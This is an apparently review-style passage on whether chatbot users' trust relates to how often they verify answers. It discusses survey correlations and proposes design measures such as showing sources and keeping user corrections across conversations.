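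Trust and checking may still be related. Pyae measured each with a single question, and people may exaggerate how often they check. When he left out five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became slightly negative (r = −0.12), so people who trust a chatbot more may check it a little less. The survey also did not measure whether the checks caught any mistakes.

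*The Decision to Verify*, which recorded the pages people visited, supports part of the argument, since checking was largely a personal habit there too. But people who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong and more accurate when it was right. Trust may therefore affect what people conclude from conflicting information, even if it has little effect on whether they look for it. If so, a flattering introduction to the assistant could still harm people who check everything.

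Checking also takes time, and people don't seem to enjoy it much. In the survey, satisfaction was more closely related to asking the chatbot to improve an answer (r = 0.48) than to checking one (r = 0.21). Pyae therefore suggests making checks easier by putting sources next to factual claims and showing the chatbot's reasoning and confidence level. The evidence on explanations and highlighted words suggests that sources are the safer choice.

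The other suggestions concern what happens after a user corrects a chatbot. Pyae proposes that corrections carry over to later conversations, and that users be able to see, change and delete the preferences the chatbot has stored. Several users asked for lasting corrections, but one worried about misinformation if a chatbot learns directly from its users. If a user's correction is wrong, the chatbot would repeat the mistake in later answers, and the user might take the agreement as confirmation. No trial has yet measured how many right and wrong answers people accept with any of these designs.
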